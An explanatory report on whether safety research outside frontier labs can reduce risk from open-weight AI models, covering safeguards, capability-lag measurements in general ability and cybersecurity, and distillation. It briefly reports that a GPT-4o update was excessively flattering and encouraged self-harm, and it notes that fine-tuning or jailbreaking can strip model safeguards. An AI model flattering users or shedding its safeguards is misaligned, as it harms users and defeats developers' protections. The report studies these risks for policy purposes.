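# Whether safety research that frontier labs do not adopt can reduce the risk from open-weight AI models

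## Open weights, frontier labs and what adoption means here

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, called weights, are the numbers a model uses to turn a user's text into a reply. Training repeatedly adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text until the replies become useful. The weights contain all of the model's abilities, from translating Portuguese to explaining how a toxin acts on the body. The company that trained the model can publish the weights or keep them private. If it keeps them private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through an interface the company controls, such as a chat app or a paid connection for programmers (an API).

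Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable current models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and their best models are closed. The best open-weight models trail them by some months and mostly come from China; Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The newest models have some dangerous capabilities, and a good deal of the research on making models safer comes from outside the frontier labs, from universities, nonprofits, government institutes and independent researchers. People disagree about whether this outside research can reduce the risk from open-weight models if the frontier labs never adopt it.

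People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its human-readable source code and a licence that lets others do nearly anything with it. The equivalent for a model would be the training code and training data, and most developers publish neither. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta published the weights and the code for running them, but kept back the training code and attached a restrictive licence. The report also lists seven levels of access. At the lowest, nobody outside the company has access to the model. The next four are use through a single app, an API, an API that also permits fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set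 of data), and downloadable weights. At the top two, the developer also releases the code and data, with or without limits on use. The step to downloadable weights matters most for misuse, because at every lower level the developer controls the computer on which the model runs.

Withholding a model's training data does not prevent tampering, because outsiders can still change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, even if they don't understand how it works inside.

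Open weights also have benefits. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests both open and closed models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. Bengio and colleagues add that groups with little money can build on systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Some safety experiments by researchers outside the labs also require access to the weights.

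### What a developer gives up on release

A request sent to a closed model goes to the developer's servers, where a classifier, typically a smaller model trained to spot dangerous requests, can stop it before the main model processes it. Another classifier can check the reply before the user sees it. The developer can keep logs, which give its staff a chance of noticing someone who makes the same forbidden request in many different ways, and can close that person's account. For sensitive uses, the developer can ask customers to prove who they are. When someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can fix the flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model.

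All of these measures need control over access. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private machine, and no text passes through the developer's servers. A developer can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, but as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out, the user can trivially disable them. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still filter and monitor what they do with it. A person with bad intentions will simply go elsewhere.

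The effects of training do travel with the file. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the released weights retain that training. If a developer removes a dangerous subject from the training data, the released model also lacks that knowledge. Neither safeguard is permanent. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic aim is tamper resistance, measured by how much data, computing and skill someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

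A developer also cannot take back open weights once it has released them. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then reverted to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users have since downloaded over three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have recalled the old one. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think that this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does little to stop anyone who has saved a copy or can get one from somebody who did.

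A safety method invented next year can go into next year's models, but not into the copies people have already downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every precaution before release matters more because a release cannot be undone.

### Uplift and marginal risk

The most serious worries about misuse concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (CBRNE, or CBRN without explosives). A model that can answer hard questions about virology does not necessarily make an attack more likely, because textbooks and search engines answer many of those questions too. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If 10 in 100 novices finish a laboratory exercise with the internet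 alone, and 16 in 100 finish it with the internet and a model, the uplift is six percentage points.

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk that the release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that called for a public consultation and a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, opened the consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In its report that July, NTIA considered only the risks that published weights add relative to other existing technologies, including closed models.

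NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than the internet already offered, but warned that future models might. The agency considered restricting published weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness, and recommended monitoring in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*. According to the summary in Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it wanted the government to track, among other things, the delay between an ability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. The finding on weapons is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

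Marginal risk is a sensible thing to ask about, but it is easy to misapply, for example by choosing the wrong baseline. If a closed model has a dangerous ability and its owner's classifiers and bans keep most people away from it, an open-weight model with the same ability may add a lot of risk, even if it scores no higher on tests. The fair comparison is with what people can actually get out of the closed model, including by jailbreaking it (phrasing requests to get past its safeguards). NTIA listed that comparison among the things it could not settle.

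The baseline also moves with each release, because developers compare a new model with existing tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that a long series of models can therefore pass the test one at a time while the total danger climbs. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss after fine-tuning it for malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluding that the result was no more dangerous than models already available. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call that standard a moving target and observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Even a careful comparison on release day misses the effects of later fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further, and that most current evaluations lack a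 systematic baseline.

### The case for going through the frontier labs

Many people who work on AI safety would say that a method is wasted if no leading lab uses it. The most powerful systems appear first at a handful of companies, and if an AI system ever escapes human control, it will probably be one of theirs. Research therefore has to reach the people who train those systems, through persuasion or law, before it is too late.

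The labs have also argued that safety research should be done on frontier models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that it is "necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. If some failures arise only in very capable systems, an outside group working on weaker ones may never see the problem it is trying to solve.

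A harsher version of this argument appears in the essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where p(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe. If researchers show that an extra safeguard is necessary and only cautious labs adopt it, the safeguard slows those labs down while reckless competitors carry on. The worry fits open weights fairly well, because a developer willing to publish a dangerous model with weak protections seems unlikely to follow research on better ones.

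The closed labs' lead is also useful in itself. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reasons that if closed models turn out trustworthy and open ones do not, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. A sceptic could conclude that the best way to reduce the risk from open-weight models is to make closed models trustworthy.

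This reasoning is most persuasive for dangers from the single most capable system in existence, and less so for misuse of published weights. A safeguard that Anthropic or OpenAI builds into its own closed model does not change weights that another company has published and someone has already downloaded. At most, it sets an example that other developers may copy.

### Four premises

The opposing argument, that outside research can reduce the risk without the frontier labs, needs four premises:

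1. Open-weight models reach dangerous abilities a limited time after closed ones.
2. The closed labs' access safeguards do not carry over to those models.
3. Methods from outside research can make misuse of released weights harder.
4. Somebody other than the closed labs will apply those methods, or can protect people without them.

Cybersecurity already provides an example of the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself. About five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had strong abilities of the same kind and lacked meaningful safeguards. Biological capabilities may not follow the same timetable, and AISI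 cautions against generalizing from its cyber tests to other abilities.

How urgently open weights need safeguards depends on how limited the delay is. If it lasted decades, there would be ample time to prepare after a closed model revealed the danger, and little urgency about safeguards. A delay of only days would leave hardly any time to start preparing, so any safeguard for the weights would have to be ready beforehand.

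The premise is limited to "harder" because sufficient effort defeats any safeguard inside the weights. It can hold even if a well-equipped team defeats the safeguards, so long as some people who would otherwise have succeeded give up or fail. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in achieving this, from choosing training data to tracing modified copies after release. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argues that useful methods exist and that they will need to differ from current safety practice, which developed around closed models.

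The last premise contains an "or", and one half of it could hold even if every attempt at tamper resistance failed. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers ask for, whether or not the safeguards inside a model survive. Petropoulos and colleagues want both kinds of protection, along with shared standards for when a developer may publish weights. Each developer currently decides this for itself.

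### Three ways for a lab not to adopt something

"Not adopted by the frontier labs" can describe different situations. In one, the closed labs ignore a method but the developers of open-weight models use it, so the closed labs' choice makes little difference to the risk from released weights. A lab that can monitor and ban its users has less need for tamper resistance, so its lack of interest is poor evidence that the method is bad. The developers to persuade are those who publish weights, who are mostly Chinese companies according to Hedlin.

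Some frontier labs also publish weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had all published weights for models below the frontier, while Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published weights for frontier models. If OpenAI filtered the training data of an open-weight model but not that of its closed flagship, it would have adopted the method for only one of the two. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a method has been adopted for each model than by each company. Companies that sell closed models may also support open ones. Google and OpenAI both signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, replied in *Our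 position on open-weights models* that the company had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

Other parties can also act on research that no developer uses. A study of where models help would-be attackers most could guide the firms that screen DNA orders. Hosting sites could use methods for tracing modified models to find and remove harmful copies. Governments also have some room to act. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

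Sometimes nobody uses the research, and then it lowers no risk, however good the paper. The sceptic is right about those cases. Someone might still use a finished method after a frightening incident, which is when Astral Codex Ten expects governments to act. By then the weights of the model involved would already be in circulation, so the method could protect only later models.

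## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most measurements from 2026 put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, a delay known as the capability lag. That range is wide for planning purposes, and much of it comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

### Calculating the lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is D − T, where D is the date the model was released and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high.

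The estimated lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 depends on the test used. Two government institutes tested the model within weeks of its release on 16 June 2026. On short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found it about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February, 131 days (a little over four months) earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, 204 days (just under seven months) before GLM-5.2.

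The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is D − T on release day, then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. An average over every day of the year is therefore higher than an average over release days alone.

A score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open one on a given day. It can move in the opposite direction to the lag. If closed models gain one point a month and open models are six months behind, the gap is six points. If closed models start gaining two points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to eight points.

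People planning defences mostly want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. D − T covers only gaps that have already closed, so any answer is a forecast. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk that a GLM model would reach the class of Anthropic's Mythos before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

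### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, across almost three years of releases. Its next estimate, in May 2026, was four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, but it covered only January to May 2026.

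For the May estimate, Epoch AI calculated the gap separately for each day in the period. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day, found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch resampled its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these resamples.

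Epoch counts an open model as matching a frontier model if it has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being better. This favors open models, because one that is probably worse can still count as a match. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The lag can be checked by hand from Epoch's published scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored slightly lower, at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. The strict rule counts only models that scored at least as high as Kimi K2.6, so the lag on its release day was about five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points above Kimi K2.6. Epoch compares a gap of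 that size to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A lag of four months therefore looks like the low end of the plausible range.

The May figure is Epoch AI's latest for general ability. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its work on the subject, also includes a narrower result from September 2026, that open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

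The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, estimates somewhat longer lags. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. A few weeks earlier, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

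CAISI bases these comparisons on item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate every task's difficulty and every model's ability together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they took somewhat different tests. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

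*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing models from all periods on a single scale, because each benchmark stops being informative once models do well on it. The paper splits the record into three eras with separate tests and measures how long open models took to match an early leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

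Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era and call the trend remarkably consistent. That seems too strong for three eras whose starting models they picked themselves, and the drop from 8.5 months to six is only about 30%. An open-weight model that catches up with the first model of an era may also still trail the current leader, since OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a new model every 51 days on average.

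### Cybersecurity

The most careful measurements of the lag concern hacking. In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

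In AISI's second test, models attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps from first access, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release.

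From both tests together, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. CAISI separately reached the same result as AISI's short tasks, rating GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's cyber tests, gives a model real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting them. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

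Two more open-weight models followed that summer. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the first, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* places it clearly above GLM-5.2 and well below the frontier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

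The second was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in August, and estimates of its lag range from zero to seven months. Z.ai reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading closed models, on the bug-finding benchmark CyberGym, which taken alone would mean no lag. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that the model did less well than Western ones on other security and coding tests. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though still behind the leaders.

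Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview and cited a CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. They work for Anthropic, which has some interest in the comparison because its closed models compete with Z.ai's. The two models may also have similar kinds of ability without being equally skilled. Abdullahi (2026) was more careful, using the verb "nears" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

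Epoch's cyber index shows a longer lag. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so the comparison is with the best closed models as of January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

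These results show how hard it is to forecast from a past lag. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. AISI warned in July that its own figure of a 4 to 7 month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Adding Epoch's seven months to that lag despite the warning would have given a forecast of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. If Fasano and colleagues are right, something close to it arrived within five months. On Epoch's index, where GLM-5.3 is at a level from before Mythos Preview, the slower forecast could still prove correct.

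Lyptus Research measured cyber ability by time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can do. Using 291 tasks, it found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, The Decoder reported. The time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle attacks roughly half as long as closed models available at the same time can.

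### Why the measurements disagree

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model doing so. Public tests are easier to prepare for because questions on the internet may end up in the training data by accident, or a developer may train a model on very similar ones. Some of the difference may also be a measurement error, since the owners of private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

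CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 91%, within the margin of error of Claude Opus 4.8's score. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, which implies a lag of two months at most. CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which implies a lag of more than four months. However, the tests differ in more than privacy. Nearly every recent model scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them, and PortBench tasks require more sustained work.

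Open-weight models tend to trail the frontier by more on longer tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The longer tasks still seem more relevant for judging the danger, since a real intrusion has many steps. But no one defends AISI's networks, so success there doesn't directly show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

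Two groups can agree on which models to compare and still disagree about what counts as catching up. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of o1-preview's score thresholds in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. But on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview, and an updated R1 closed the gap only in May, so they put the lag at 8.5 months.

All these calculations start from the date a lab released or announced a closed model, but the model existed before then. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Moving T back to the end of Mythos's training would add nearly four months to a lag measured from Fable 5's release. Epoch AI also expects its estimate to be too low, because the leading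 labs do not always release their most capable models.

Elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, can also shift a result by months. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about one and three-quarter doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate, so changing the token budget can shift a result by more than the whole lag. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

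Most of these tests also don't account for price. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. For the price of one full run with Opus, someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step.

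High scores can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | Earlier reading | Latest reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Slightly longer |
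| Overall ability (CAISI) | 8 months, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 months, GLM-5.2 | Shorter, over a few weeks |
| Catch-up time by era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months, reasoning era | 4.8 and 6 months, agent era | Shorter |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks (AISI) | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 | Shorter |
| Cyber index (Barry) | None | 6 to 7 months, GLM-5.3 | Unknown |
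| Cyber time horizon (The Decoder) | None | 5.7 months | Unknown |

In cybersecurity, the lag shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026. The best evidence is AISI's comparison, since the same institute ran similar tests in both years, and CAISI's results are consistent with it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, was worse at cyber and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old. By June 2026, the best open-weight model was about four months behind on CAISI's cyber tests. Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because Epoch uses different benchmarks from AISI and there is no earlier reading on the same index.

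The evidence is mixed on whether the lag in general ability is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the lag grew by a month. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues, however, report that open models are catching up faster. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but that drop comes from comparing two models from different companies, released less than two months apart, so it may only reflect Z.ai having the better model. Overall, the general lag seems to have stayed within about three to ten months since early 2025, with no clear trend.

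Open models can quickly become more dangerous even if their lag stays constant, because they keep improving at nearly the same pace as closed ones. GLM-5.3 may be half a year behind, but Epoch AI found that it could use Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

### Biology and chemistry

None of these figures measures the lag for biological or chemical weapons, and the cyber lag can't be used to estimate it. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so hacking is easy to test and practise. Much of the difficulty in biology is in laboratory work, and most laboratory tasks have no comparable automatic check.

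CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes results from public science tests that mix biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and about five points behind it on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems. These scores suggest that the lag in textbook science is short. However, open models tend to look strongest on public tests, and answering an exam question is very different from getting an experiment to work.

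The other is a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models that CAISI tested. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that answered every question confidently and wrongly would look the most dangerous. The result therefore shows only how readily GLM-5.2 refuses and is not evidence that it is ahead in biology.

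Measuring the biology lag properly would require testing open and closed models on the same practical tasks, on dates that allow a D − T calculation, with refusals disabled and experts grading the answers for correctness. The lag could be longer than the cyber lag if would-be attackers mainly need help with laboratory troubleshooting, which public tests barely cover. It could be close to zero if they mostly lack textbook knowledge.

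## What narrows or widens the gap

Companies that publish weights have far less computing power than the leading American labs, yet their models have stayed about three to ten months behind the frontier since early 2025. People in Washington usually attribute this to distillation, the cause whose effect is hardest to estimate.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) thousands or millions of questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model (the student) to imitate the rest. This appeals to companies short of computing power because each compute-heavy query only has to run once, and the developer can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly. A former Alibaba engineer explained this to Reuters for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

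The published examples of distillation are modest. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. It also noted that a student model can't acquire all of a leading model's abilities through distillation, and that the student's developer still needs advanced chips.

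In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI alleged distillation on a much larger scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the companies used resellers to get around regional bans, and that distillation is the core of their strategy and has significantly shortened their development times. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 the same summer, so if this is true, Moonshot trained on Fable 5's answers and released the resulting model within about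 three months of Fable 5's release.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

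A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither side estimated how much distillation contributed.

A good estimate of how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers. Only the accused companies could do that at full scale, and they have little reason to publish the result. The American labs can count suspicious requests but can't see which answers a competitor trained on. A small set of excellent worked solutions, added late in training, can improve a model a great deal, so the number of distilled tokens doesn't show how much they helped. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, according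 to Cloutier and colleagues, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total.

Some details in the agencies' advisory are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Data from GPT-5 might have gone into a later version of V3, but it can't have gone into R1.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, probably explains much of open models' catching up. Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a stronger model's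 answers are less of a shortcut.

Labs can buy the tasks and scoring programs, known as environments. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert writes that the leading US labs pay very large sums for new environments and that the followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If that is right, competitors would still have a way to keep up even if American companies blocked every attempt at distillation.

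### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing, for example by filtering the data better or changing the model's design. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They gave each model a capability score C, based on its results across many benchmarks, and related it to F, the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

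C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability extra computing adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same score with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained at several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

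A sixfold fall in training compute over a year means a fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, in six months. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 4.1 × 10^25 in six months and 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. If a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $139 million today, $57 million in six months and $23 million in a year, even with no fall in chip prices.

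The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. Separate estimates from the three Llama families were four, five and twenty times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50.

| Yearly improvement | Computing needed after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | 100% | 100% |
| 6× (central estimate) | 41% | 17% |
| 50× | 14% | 2% |

Small experiments suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

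However, Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26. Many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026) discusses this pattern at length in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Alibaba or Moonshot can use a method that only works at large scale, while a university group may gain almost nothing from it.

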